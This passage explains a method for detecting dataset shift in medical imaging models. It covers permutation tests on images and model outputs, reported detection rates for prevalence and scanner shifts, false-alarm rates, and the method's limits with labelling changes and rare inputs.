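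This measure is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows when images resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set. The method tests whether a value is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the images between the two sets many times and recalculating the measure each time.

Both comparisons are necessary. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the proportion of women among chest X-rays, the output test noticed less than 5% of the shifts, no more than its expected rate of false alarms. With 250 mammography exams, it found only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while image comparisons with trained networks found at least 80%. For changes in prevalence, the output test did better. The full method identified the type of shift at these average rates:

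| Shift | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and covariate shift together | 1,000 | 85% |

Roschewitz and colleagues produced these shifts by resampling public collections, so they knew the correct result of each test and could repeat it 200 times. Real shifts, however, may be less clear-cut. When there was no shift, the tests raised a false alarm about 5% of the time on most data sets. A hospital that ran them weekly should therefore expect two or three false alarms a year.

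The method can't detect a change in the relation between input and output if the images stay the same. (The paper defines prevalence shift as leaving P(y given x) unchanged, but estimating prevalence this way requires P(x given y) to stay the same.) A similar test on the Nigerian records could show that the women's measurements differed from those in the Asian data, but not whether clinicians had defined high risk differently. Someone would have to label new cases to find that out.

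A detected shift may also be harmless, since with enough images even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Meanwhile, a rare but dangerous input can go unnoticed. If one image in 1,000 shows an unfamiliar condition, a batch of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. For rare conditions, checking each input as it arrives makes more sense, as mapmakers do when they grey out places too different from their training data.
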